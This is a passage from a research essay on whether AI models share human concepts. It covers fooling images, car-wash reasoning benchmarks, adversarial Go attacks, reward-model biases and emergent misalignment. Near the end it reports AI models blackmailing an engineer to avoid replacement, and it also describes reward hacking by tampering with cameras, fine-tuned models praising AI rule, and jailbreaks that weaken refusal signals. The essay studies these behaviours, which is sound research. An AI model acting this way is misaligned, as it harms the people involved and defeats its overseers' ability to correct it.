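where Pᵣ is the layer with r × r blocks, "resize" enlarges it to full size, and tanh keeps the result between 0 and 1. Changing one block in a coarse layer changes thousands of pixels together, so the search can build up broad shapes instead of fine noise. The researchers also shifted the picture at random and added noise at every step, which removes the advantage of patterns that work only in one exact position.

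CLIP therefore gives high scores to both pictures of volcanoes and static, and the search method determines which turn up. The examples don't show how often the method succeeds, and Fort and Whitaker found that some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. They also had to penalize similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", because CLIP otherwise tended to give higher scores to pictures with the caption written in them.

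The layers add knowledge about natural images that CLIP's score does not enforce by itself. Feather and colleagues avoided such additions because they can hide what a network is insensitive to. When they did add a preference for smooth pictures, people recognized AlexNet's metamers more often, but still less often than an adversarially trained network's.

### The argument about faces

The same distinction between recognizing something and searching for whatever scores highest appears in a dispute about whether AI systems could learn human values. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile. If a description of what people want leaves out one component, such as their dislike of boredom, the best future by that description might be one pleasant moment repeated forever.

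Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet networks trained on photographs almost never generate a face without one. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, and an adult writing down human values from memory may leave out boredom, but a network that learns from many examples makes smaller mistakes.

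Grace assumes that a network can learn values from examples much as it learns faces, that the remaining errors will be small, and that small errors do little harm. People's values also differ, and few people regard every difference as a catastrophe. Grace makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its trainers want.

Critics answered that, out of all possible pictures, the one a network scores as most face-like will not be a human face. They consider this the right test because an AI pursuing a goal searches for high-scoring options. For example, someone who wants an excellent essay does not want the most typical one.

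Defenders replied that this confuses two kinds of network. A generator turns random numbers into a face, and setting those numbers to their most probable values produces a normal face. The strange pictures come from maximizing the output of a network that scores faces, a method people don't use to generate portraits. Defenders also suspect that a picture optimized to activate a person's own face detectors would look bizarre.

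Brain recordings give that suspicion some support. In the monkey experiments by Guo and colleagues, perturbed pictures produced stronger responses at sites in the visual cortex than the natural categories those sites normally respond to most. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* compares two sets of ten pictures, one of objects with illusory faces and one of ordinary objects. People had rated both sets about 3 out of 10 for how easily they could see a face. Cells that respond to faces fired more for the illusory faces, so their activity does not simply track how face-like a picture looks to people. As with the monkey sites, though, it may be harder to fool a person than to make single cells respond to the wrong picture.

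### Two kinds of small error

Whether small errors are harmless depends on where they occur. Let U(s) be the true value of an option s and U′(s) the value a system has learned to assign. Let s* be the best option by U and s′ the best by U′. If the two values never differ by more than ε, then

U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε.

The system loses at most 2ε, however hard it searches. Differences in taste between two reasonable people may be of this kind.

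An error can also be small in the sense that it is rare, even if the system is wildly wrong when it occurs. Suppose one option in a million gets a false score higher than any correct score. The chance that 10 random options include one of these is 1 in 100,000, but a system that scores 10 million options and picks the highest will choose one 99.995% of the time. Fooling images are errors of this second kind, and methods that follow the network's gradients find them far faster than random sampling would.

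Grace's critics expect learned values to have errors of the second kind. A system might learn to give a high score to any situation in which the cameras show that all is well, even one where it has tampered with the cameras. They also point out that generated faces resemble existing examples, whereas nobody has examples of plans better than any human could devise. The obvious way to get such plans is to optimize against a learned judge, and current judges of faces fail when they are optimized against. Plans are also harder to check than faces. Anyone can spot a bad face at a glance, and one bad face in a million does little damage, but people can mistake a harmful plan for a good one.

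A system could also combine the two methods. Some image generators sample typical pictures while a classifier steers them towards a chosen label. A planner could sample realistic plans while a value model steers it towards good ones. Staying close to typical cases helps avoid inputs that the value model would get wrong. Critics object that this gives up quality for typicality, and that many good futures would look very unusual today. One critic predicted that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces would produce nightmarish faces, if any, when steered towards faces by a classifier.

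### Searching with a concept or against it

The dispute depends largely on whether a system searches for extreme inputs to its own concept. An agent can have a goal without searching for such inputs. For example, one child might want to work hard, while another wants to do whatever their mother would rate as working hard. While both are young, they behave alike. As the second child becomes cleverer, they have a reason to look for flaws in their mother's judgment, because exploiting a flaw earns a higher rating. The first child has no such reason, because fooling their mother or themselves doesn't get any work done.

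On this view, a value is something that influences which plans an agent considers and chooses. The agent uses the value to change the world and does not try to make the value respond as strongly as possible. For example, someone who loves sweets does not look for the thought that would most excite their craving. The value can therefore be imperfect in many unusual situations, as long as the agent rarely enters them. An agent that can reflect on its own thinking would even avoid inputs likely to mislead it, because being misled would keep it from getting what it wants.

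This answers the claim that a goal must hold up against every possible input, but two difficulties remain. First, any agent that compares plans will sometimes choose a plan because it has overrated that plan, and the risk grows with the number and strangeness of the plans it compares. The more an agent's usefulness depends on finding plans nobody has thought of, the harder it is to keep to familiar ones. Second, training has to produce an agent like the first child, not the second, and if trainers reward whatever they judge to be good work, both children's motives fit the training record.

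If a system searches for the inputs that score highest on a concept, its safety depends on whether further training can remove high-scoring inputs that aren't examples of the concept. The evidence from vision is mixed. Digit classifiers could still be fooled by new images after each round of retraining, but adversarial training made metamers more recognizable and made some generated samples look like horses and dogs instead of static. The searches that produced these samples stopped at 90% confidence, so they do not show which images the networks would score highest.

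## Heuristic shortcuts in language models' reasoning

Text contains accidental regularities, as photographs do. A language model can answer most questions of a familiar kind by a rule of thumb, then give a foolish answer when one unusual detail makes the rule fail. The networks that labelled gulls in forests as landbirds could tell the birds apart once researchers retrained the last layer. A language model that gives a foolish answer may likewise have the relevant concept but not use it, or it may lack the concept.

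### Shared words, sums and altered problems

"The judge was thanked by the lawyer" implies that the lawyer thanked the judge, but not that the judge thanked the lawyer. A system that relies only on shared words will accept both conclusions. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested models on sentences like these and found that they usually accepted the false conclusions too. In the sentence pairs used to train the models, a conclusion that reused the words of the first sentence was usually true. Current chat models learn from far more text and seldom make this mistake.

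Shortcuts are less obvious in arithmetic, because the answers can be right. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues looked inside language models as they solved short sums and found no sign of the column method taught in schools. Instead, individual neurons responded to simple patterns. For 347 + 285, one neuron might promote answers between 625 and 640 and another might promote answers ending in 2. Only 632 fits both. This resembles the way people estimate a total and check its last digit.

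*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, describes a cruder heuristic. Some models treated operations as if their order did not matter, as though 5 − 3 equalled 3 − 5. This worked on problems with a fixed layout but failed when researchers shuffled the statements. These findings concern answers that models gave without writing out their steps. Current models can write them out, which according to the survey helps most in mathematics and logic.

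In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in school math word problems. Models' scores fell more with new numbers than with new names, and fell further when the problem included an irrelevant remark. Models have improved so much at mathematics since 2024 that the size of those drops doesn't indicate how much the best current models' scores would fall. Testing several versions of a problem is still useful because a score on one version cannot show which rule produced the answer.

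### The car wash

In February 2026 a social media user who wanted to wash a car asked four chat assistants: "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the question to each model ten times. Five models gave the correct answer, "drive", every time, and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question by choosing one of two buttons, 71.5% chose "drive", and seven models gave that answer more often.

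Some of the explanations were stranger than the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic car wash might require driving the car in, and then recommended walking. Sonar Pro sometimes said "drive", which would have counted as correct in an ordinary test, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution.

Models also struggle with similar questions that don't involve car washes. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) asked eight models five of these questions, such as whether to walk or sail to a dock for a boat repair. The models averaged 40% accuracy, though Tang did not formally compare them with humans. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 142 everyday questions with an unstated constraint. Accuracy averaged 61.5% when the constraint was that an object had to be at the destination, compared with 82% to 93% for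 other constraints, such as a shop being closed.

### Asking again without the constraint

Li and colleagues argue that even a correct answer to such questions is ambiguous. A model may answer "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it defaults to driving as the safe choice. Removing the need for the car distinguishes these explanations. Someone who only wants to buy a gift card there can walk, so a model that still answers "drive" was probably not responding to the need for the car in the original question.

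They built 100 pairs of questions on this principle. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" is enough to remove the constraint, because a couch is too heavy to carry. Five people judged each version, and Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of them agreed on the best action in each version and the change reversed that action. They then measured *selectivity*:

S = p_A − p_R,

where p_A is how often a model chooses the action the constraint requires when the constraint applies, and p_R is how often it chooses the same action when the constraint is gone.

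Suppose a model must choose between carrying an item home and fetching it with a vehicle, and it answers each version of the question seven times. If it chooses the vehicle every time for the couch and twice for the lamp, S is 1 − 2/7, or about 0.71. A model that always chooses the vehicle gets 1 − 1 = 0, though it would score perfectly on a test that asked only about couches.

| Model | Constraint applies (p_A) | Constraint removed (p_R) | Selectivity (S) |
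|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
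| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint but ranks fourth because it often acted on constraints that had been removed. The human score is somewhat too high because the same ratings were used to choose which pairs to keep. Some models may have seen the car wash question in training, since it was already famous. Paired scoring partly corrects for this, because a model that has only memorized "drive" will also wrongly answer "drive" when the car is not needed.

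The two kinds of error are not equally serious, because someone who tries to carry a couch home will fail, while someone who takes a van to fetch a lamp only wastes fuel. A high p_R may therefore reflect caution more than a misunderstanding of lamps. Missed constraints are more informative, and they were concentrated in the 16 pairs where an object had to be at the destination. On those pairs, GPT-5.4 chose the workable action 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose it.

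Paired scoring also changes how well better prompts appear to fix the problem. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success on the car wash question from 0% to 85% by telling it to set out the situation and the task before answering. Giving it facts about the car and where it was parked raised success only to 30%. But *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same kind of instruction produced 100% success on its own with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only 0% to 30% inside a longer prompt of the sort companies use in products.

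Neither experiment tested whether the model would also say "drive" when the car wasn't needed. Li and colleagues used their pairs to test three prompts on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. A fourth prompt told models to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was unavailable. This hardly changed how often DeepSeek R1 respected real constraints, but it made the model apply constraints that weren't there 31 percentage points more often.

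### Moving the car wash further away

If a model understood that the car has to be there, the distance should not matter. Li and colleagues tested this with seven models whose weights anyone can download, which let them read off the probability of each answer exactly. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

which is positive when the model favours walking. For comparison, they did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

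If the constraint governed the decision, s would stay below zero for the car wash at every distance, and the curve would be flat. Instead, the curve for the car wash fell with distance much as the coffee curve did, only from a lower starting point. Writing δ for the size of the shift, the pattern was roughly

s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee) + δ.

The table shows four of the models:

| Model | s for coffee at 10 m | s for car wash at 10 m | Favours driving for coffee from | Favours driving to car wash from |
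|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | Never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B gave "walk" about 4,400 times the probability of "drive" for coffee (e^8.4) and about 130 times for the car wash (e^4.9). The need for the car cut the odds in favour of walking by a factor of about 33, but they started so high that "walk" remained the more probable answer. GPT-OSS-120B got the car wash right at every distance, apparently because its initial bias towards walking was small. Its curve still fell as the distance grew.

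Li and colleagues support their interpretation with high correlations between the two curves, from 0.80 to 0.97 for the car wash. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate. The distances at which models switched to driving are more convincing, because a model that recommends walking to a car wash 1 kilometre away and driving to one 2 kilometres away is evidently responding to the distance.

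However, the test measures only first answers, because Li and colleagues had each model respond without any written reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking to a coffee shop even when it was 100 kilometres away, which it would be unlikely to recommend after brief reasoning. Li and colleagues also did not test people, whose first answers might depend on distance too.

### Whether the knowledge is missing or unused

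The models' behaviour suggests that they have much of the relevant knowledge. In a third version of the 100 questions, Li and colleagues added a clause that stated the constraint without giving the answer, for example that the couch is far too heavy to carry. All ten models then chose correctly at least 95% of the time. A clause of the same length about the couch's grey cover made almost no difference. Models can therefore use the fact when the question states it, but they sometimes fail to consider it unprompted.

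Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, found further evidence by testing 12 models on 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out, such as refuelling a battery-powered car at a petrol station. Each request included numbers that suggested a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time. These were the newest models tested, both from April 2026, and later ones may do better. Wu and colleagues chose requests that had already misled a model, so the scores do not show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

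Wu and colleagues then retested cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but helped anyway. When asked about the underlying fact without the misleading request, the models gave a sound answer more than 90% of the time. But noticing the problem already required some of that knowledge. They did not retest the harder cases, in which a model never mentioned the problem. These made up between 29% and 60% of all requests for these four models.

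Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained linear probes on the internal states of two models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, to predict whether the constraint applied. As a model reads a question, each layer produces a list of numbers for every word or part of a word, and the probes used the list at the last position. On scenarios not used in training, they were right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 50% for guessing.

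To test whether the models used this information, they turned to *activation patching*, which copies activity from one run of a model into another:

1. Give the model the question with the constraint stated, and save the list of numbers at the last position in one layer.
2. Give it the question with the constraint unstated, and replace the list at the same place with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and measure how much the answer has moved.

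The measure is log p(correct answer) − log p(tempting answer), averaged over 100 scenarios. As a check, the same activity was patched into the version without the constraint, where a good repair should change little.

| Model | Question | Before patching | After patching | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Constraint applies but is unstated | 1.40 | 7.78 | +6.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | Constraint removed | 1.66 | 0.82 | −0.84 |
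| GPT-OSS-20B | Constraint applies but is unstated | 0.49 | 0.42 | −0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Constraint removed | 0.05 | 0.07 | +0.03 |

In Qwen3-14B, the procedure changed the log-odds of the correct answer by 6.38, which multiplies the odds by about 590. It had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers conclude that both models encode the constraint but fail to use it in the decision, and that one layer's activity is enough to correct this in Qwen3-14B but not in GPT-OSS-20B.

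The result for Qwen3-14B is the stronger of the two, although "repair" overstates it, since the model already favoured the correct answer on average before patching. In the version without the constraint, the saved activity pushed the model only slightly towards "drive". The push should have been strong if the activity had carried a finished answer, such as "drive", instead of the constraint.

The lack of effect in GPT-OSS-20B is harder to interpret. Before patching, the model barely favoured either answer, so it may not yet have chosen one at the place the researchers patched. In that case, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the model uses the constraint later. The researchers note that patching several layers might have an effect even though patching one did not.

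### What the probe may have read

The claim that both models know the constraint rests on the probes, which had to distinguish questions with a constraint from rewritten questions without one. The probes could succeed by detecting a consistent difference in wording instead of the constraint.

The wording differed, because the items apparently came from Li and colleagues' earlier benchmark, not their 100 validated pairs. Li, Krishnan and Padman name that benchmark as their source and collected their data from commercial models in May 2026, before Li and colleagues froze the plan for the validated test in July. The scores also suggest this, since GPT-OSS-120B was right on 87.2% of the questions without a constraint in both the companion study and the earlier benchmark, but on 76.3% in the validated pairs.

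When Li and colleagues audited 100 of the earlier rewrites, only 4 met their standard for a minimal change. The originals and rewrites differed in length by about 10 words on average, compared with 0.25 in the validated pairs. In one case, a question about washing a car before a road trip became one about collecting a gift card for a friend's birthday. A probe could tell the originals from the rewrites by detecting an errand for a small object, or just a phrase common in the rewrites. Testing on new scenarios doesn't rule this out, because the same rewriting habits could affect the whole collection.

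The probes' accuracy at different depths adds to the doubt. In GPT-OSS-20B, the probes reached 82% accuracy after only two layers, close to their maximum of 88%. Early layers tend to reflect individual words and short phrases, and two layers seem too few to work out that a car must travel to be washed. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose more gradually, from 77% after two layers to 94.5% after 27, which makes it more plausible that those probes detected something beyond wording.

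Other results from the companion study also need checking. It reports that prompts asking models to reason about prerequisites made them apply constraints that were absent far more often. Li and colleagues found almost no such effect on the validated pairs. One of the companion study's tables also lists an accuracy of −0.02, which is impossible. Grading may be part of the problem, because both the earlier benchmark and the companion study used another language model as judge. When Li and colleagues gave a judge the original constraint, it marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to questions without that constraint.

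A better test would be to train the probe on validated pairs with some kinds of constraint, such as weight, and test it on pairs with others, such as opening hours. Even in validated pairs, "couch" and "lamp" differ in ways unrelated to the question, so a probe trained only on weight might just detect heavy objects. If it also worked for opening hours, it would have to be detecting something closer to "this plan won't work". Li and colleagues describe probing and patching on minimal pairs as a natural next step.

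Until then, the case for unused knowledge rests mainly on behaviour. Models answer correctly when someone states the constraint, and usually when someone asks about the underlying fact on its own. This is good evidence that they have the facts, but weaker evidence that they internally represent the constraint as applying and fail to use that representation in the decision, because a model might know that couches are heavy and never connect this with the question.

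### Mistakes that people also make

People reason badly in predictable ways too. Many accept the argument "all flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true. Replacing "roses" with "cats" keeps the form and makes the mistake obvious. Psychologists call this tendency to accept arguments with believable conclusions *belief bias*. It is one of several *content effects*, in which an argument's subject influences judgments that should depend only on its form. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found similar effects in language models in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024).

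In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) distinguish errors that people usually avoid from errors that models and people share. Shared errors aren't necessarily evidence of shared concepts, even if errors that people avoid seem to be evidence against them, because a model can pick up errors from people. Song and colleagues trace some of the models' biases to human mistakes in the training text, and others to feedback from biased people. A model whose training text often contains a popular wrong answer to a puzzle can repeat that answer without understanding the puzzle.

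An error that a system shares with people is better evidence that it has a concept when making the error requires that concept. A system tends to accept the conclusion about roses only if it treats roses as flowers, so the error suggests that it shares that belief with people. The error is weaker evidence about whether the system has the concept of a valid argument, since making it means failing to apply that concept.

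The evidence is also better if models and people make errors on the same new questions more often than chance would produce, and if the same changes make those errors more or less common. Error consistency measures the first of these for pictures. As an example of the second, Pan and colleagues cite a finding that on some psychological tasks where deliberating makes people less accurate, asking models to write out their reasoning made them less accurate too.

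The car wash question does not yet meet these standards. In Wunderlich's test, 28.5% of people gave the same wrong answer as most models, but some may have pressed a button without reading carefully. If people and models fail for the same reason, people should also make fewer mistakes as the distance grows, and nearly none when they are told that the car has to be there. The 100 validated pairs can't be used to find lapses that people and models share, because Li and colleagues dropped any question on which too many raters disagreed.

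Nearly all the people who answered "walk" presumably know what a car wash is and would recognize their mistake if someone pointed it out, so the same answer from a model does not by itself show that the model lacks the concept. The evidence would be stronger if the model still recommended walking after being told that the car was at home, or could not say what would go wrong if the owner arrived on foot.

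## Whether the findings carry over to abstract and evaluative concepts

When a model recommends walking to a car wash, the user can see that something is wrong. A model that misapplies "harm", "honesty" or "fairness" may do more damage, and the mistake may be harder to notice. These words express *evaluative* concepts, which judge things as good or bad as well as describing them. The findings about vision suggest a worry about such concepts, which runs by analogy:

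1. Vision models matched people on ordinary photographs but relied partly on features that people ignore.
2. Language models match people in ordinary talk about harm, honesty and fairness.
3. Both kinds of model learn by adjusting their weights to reduce errors on examples.
4. So language models may also rely on something other than what people mean by these words, and may misapply them in unfamiliar cases.

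The experiments with relabelled and shuffled pictures support the first premise, and a short conversation with any current chat assistant supports the second. The third is true but very general. Several rules usually fit the same examples, whether photographs or sentences, just as "green" and "grue" both fit the emeralds examined so far. That is a good reason to test language models on unfamiliar cases, but it doesn't show which wrong rules they might have learned, or how likely they are to have learned one.

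### How moral language differs from pictures

Text already uses human concepts, whereas the pixels in an image are not divided into cat and background. A sentence such as "He had lied to her, so she stopped trusting him" connects lying with trust, and a model has to learn many such connections to predict text well. Its training therefore covers the inferences people draw from a concept, which a plain image classifier never learns. But text mostly records what people say about conduct. A model could learn which acts people call honest without learning to recognize dishonesty in its own actions, such as sending a misleading email that nobody has labelled dishonest.

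Evaluative questions also lack agreed answers. Whether a photograph shows a cat depends on what was in front of the camera, but no comparable fact settles whether two people should split a prize equally or according to the work each did. People who understand fairness disagree about this, so a model's answer is evidence of a different concept only if it falls outside the range of answers such people give.

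Finally, researchers can keep a change to a picture within 2 brightness levels per pixel, but text has no such scale. Adding "not" to a sentence adds only three letters but reverses its meaning. The closest equivalent to an adversarial perturbation is a rewording that makes no moral difference, and deciding which rewordings qualify is itself a moral judgment. For example, people disagree about whether it matters morally if a doctor "killed" a patient or "let the patient die".

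Wentworth distinguishes human values from their *inputs*, the things people care about, such as liberty or other people's pain. Wentworth thought it at least 85% likely that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and covers these inputs, but was less certain that human values themselves are natural abstractions, mainly because values can differ so much between distant cultures. Two people who disagree about how much liberty to give up for safety still share the concept of liberty, since they could hardly have the argument otherwise. A model might likewise understand liberty but weigh it as no person would. Experiments on recognizing cats can bear on the inputs, but they don't show how a model would weigh them, because labelling a cat involves nothing like that weighing.

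### Three ways to go wrong

Suppose a car dealer tells a buyer that a car has had only one owner but leaves out that the owner was a taxi company. The dealer may not understand that a true statement can deceive, may understand this in general but not consider whether this statement does, or may see that it deceives and make it anyway. Examples of misleading truths might help in the first case and a reminder might help in the second, but neither would do much in the third.

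A language model can also lack a concept, have it but not use it, or use it to make judgments that don't affect what the model does.

Findings about perception are relevant to the first two failures. Metamers and fooling images show where a network sorts pictures differently from people, which is some evidence that it lacks part of a concept. The networks that mislabelled gulls in forests but recognized them on grey backgrounds had learned the features needed to identify gulls but did not use them in the forest pictures. No result from image classification is relevant to the third failure, because a classifier has no further choice to make after it produces a label. The dispute about generated faces is more relevant, since it concerns systems that search for high scores, but the danger there is errors in the score.

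### Go programs and encircled groups

Researchers can test the findings outside perception with the board game Go, where the rules determine the right answer. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The best programs play far better than any person, so weak overall ability cannot explain their mistakes.

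In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search explores how the game might continue. They trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could use KataGo's network to predict its replies, but it had no access to the weights and had to play legal moves.

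The first opponent won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass too early. After the researchers blocked this, a second opponent learned to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group of the opponent's stones, then surround the ring and capture it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo stronger than the best human players. At 10 million positions per move, it still won 72% of 50 games. Yet amateurs can beat this opponent. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned this strategy from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

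Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to its training. The researchers themselves alternated nine rounds of attack and defence, and also built a new program around a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design was to blame. They then trained new opponents against each program:

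| Defence | New opponent's win rate at 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer instead of a convolutional network | 78% |

All three opponents used rings. Programs trained against one version of the attack learned to defeat it but lost to other versions, such as those with a larger ring or a smaller group inside it. People find these versions about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn".

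That may be slightly too strong. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity in two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed a ring of stones in one of them. A few channels in one layer responded very differently, and training on ring positions had changed the same channels. Even before that training, the network therefore registered something about the ring but misjudged its safety. This is still the best evidence here of a system that lacks part of a concept. KataGo judges ordinary groups superbly but fails to judge the safety of a shape that any amateur can learn to handle.

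The KataGo result shows that a highly capable system can still fail to classify unusual cases as humans would, even where the answer is objective. It is weaker evidence about values, because KataGo learned by playing against itself and never studied human explanations of Go, whereas language models learn from vast amounts of human writing about right and wrong. KataGo also failed only in assessing the board, since every move was still aimed at winning.

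### What reward models respond to

Companies often train chat assistants with the help of a *reward model*, which predicts how much people would approve of a response. Raters compare pairs of responses, and training adjusts the scores r to fit the raters' choices using

p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

The assistant then learns to produce responses with high scores. The reward model is the part of this process closest to a classifier for good responses, so it is a natural place to look for reliance on surface features of a response, comparable to image classifiers' reliance on texture.

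Response length is one candidate for a shortcut in reward models. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Prasann Singhal and colleagues trained assistants with a reward that depended only on length, and this reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary reward models had produced. A reward for length can also override a reward for correctness. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and every 100 words earn 0.2. A correct answer of 100 words scores 1.2 and a wrong one of 700 words scores 1.4, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people would prefer the wrong answer 55% of the time.

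Style can have the same effect. *RM-Bench* (2024), by Yantao Liu and colleagues, paired correct responses with subtly wrong ones and varied their length and formatting. When the wrong response had the more elaborate style, leading reward models of the time averaged 46.6% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing. Newer models may do better.

These findings resemble texture bias but may have a different cause. The labels on the cat photographs were correct, and the networks learned to predict them from texture. Raters often prefer long, polished answers, so a reward model that favours length may be predicting their approval accurately. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written response that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct one. In such cases the reward model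 has learned a human preference, though not the one its makers wanted. This is weak evidence about whether the assistant itself has a concept of honesty.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) searches more directly for odd judgments. The researchers had ten open reward models score every possible single-token answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Models trained for similar purposes ranked the answers quite differently. The scores also depended on how the question was framed, and they tended to be too high for common words. Since all these models were supposed to capture human approval, their disagreements mean that at least some of them captured it badly.

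However, reward models are trained on full responses, so a single word is an unusual input for them, much as static is for an image classifier. Strange scores for single words therefore show where a reward model could go wrong if an assistant searched widely for high scores, but they are weaker evidence about how the model scores ordinary answers.

### The same dilemma in different words

A moral verdict should not depend on whether "yes" means acting or not acting. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested this in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). They first gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and to 285 people in the United States. In dilemmas that set a moral rule against a better overall outcome, the models had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing. In a second study, with 474 people, they reworded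 the questions so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. Most models, unlike people, leaned towards "no" with either wording, so their advice reversed when the wording changed.

Wording affects people's judgments too. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the option with a certain outcome was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when it was described as meaning that 400 would die. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman later found that the order of moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. So a change in a model's verdict is weak evidence that its concept isn't humanlike unless people's verdicts stay the same under the same change, as they did in the "yes" and "no" test.

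When a model answers "no" to two opposite questions about a moral dilemma, a missing concept is not the most likely explanation. The answers contradict each other, so at most one can reflect a judgment about the dilemma. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and traced such biases to that training. A habit of saying "no" added late in training could leave the underlying moral concepts intact but unused, much as replacing a network's last layer can change its answers without changing its features.

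### Bad behaviour that spreads

Researchers can train a model in one setting and measure how it behaves in others without mentioning concepts. The results are still evidence about the model's concepts, because the pattern of which behaviours carry over shows which situations the model treats as alike.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not warn the user. On a selected set of questions about other subjects, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, such as praising the idea of AI ruling over people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. OpenAI lists harmful advice, deception and sabotage of safety research among the effects that researchers have since found after similarly narrow training.

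In a control experiment, the user asked for the same flawed code for a computer security class, and training on those examples did not make the model hostile. Since the code was the same, the model must have responded to the difference between harming an unsuspecting user and helping a willing one. Insecure code and hostile advice have almost no words in common, so whatever linked them was fairly abstract.

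Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found a direction in one badly behaved model's internal activity. Removing that direction from models trained on other harmful data greatly reduced their misbehaviour too. The direction might represent something like "a villain" rather than "wrong" in general. Either way, it groups cases much as people would, which is further evidence against the idea that these models have only a superficial grasp of evaluative words.

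This evidence is less reassuring about how models behave. A model that behaves badly across unrelated subjects needs some grasp of what people consider bad, so it is closer to having the concept and not acting on it than to lacking the concept. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). Some prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards weakened its internal signal for refusing but left the signal that the request was harmful largely intact.

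### Training in ethical advice

If bad behaviour can spread from narrow training, good behaviour might too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which a model acting on its own could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. In one, a model about to be replaced learns of an engineer's affair. Claude models that chose blackmail there often recognized what they were doing. One wrote that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail" and then put its assigned goal first. If the written reasoning reflects how the model decided, it had the concept of blackmail and applied it to its own action, but acted against it.

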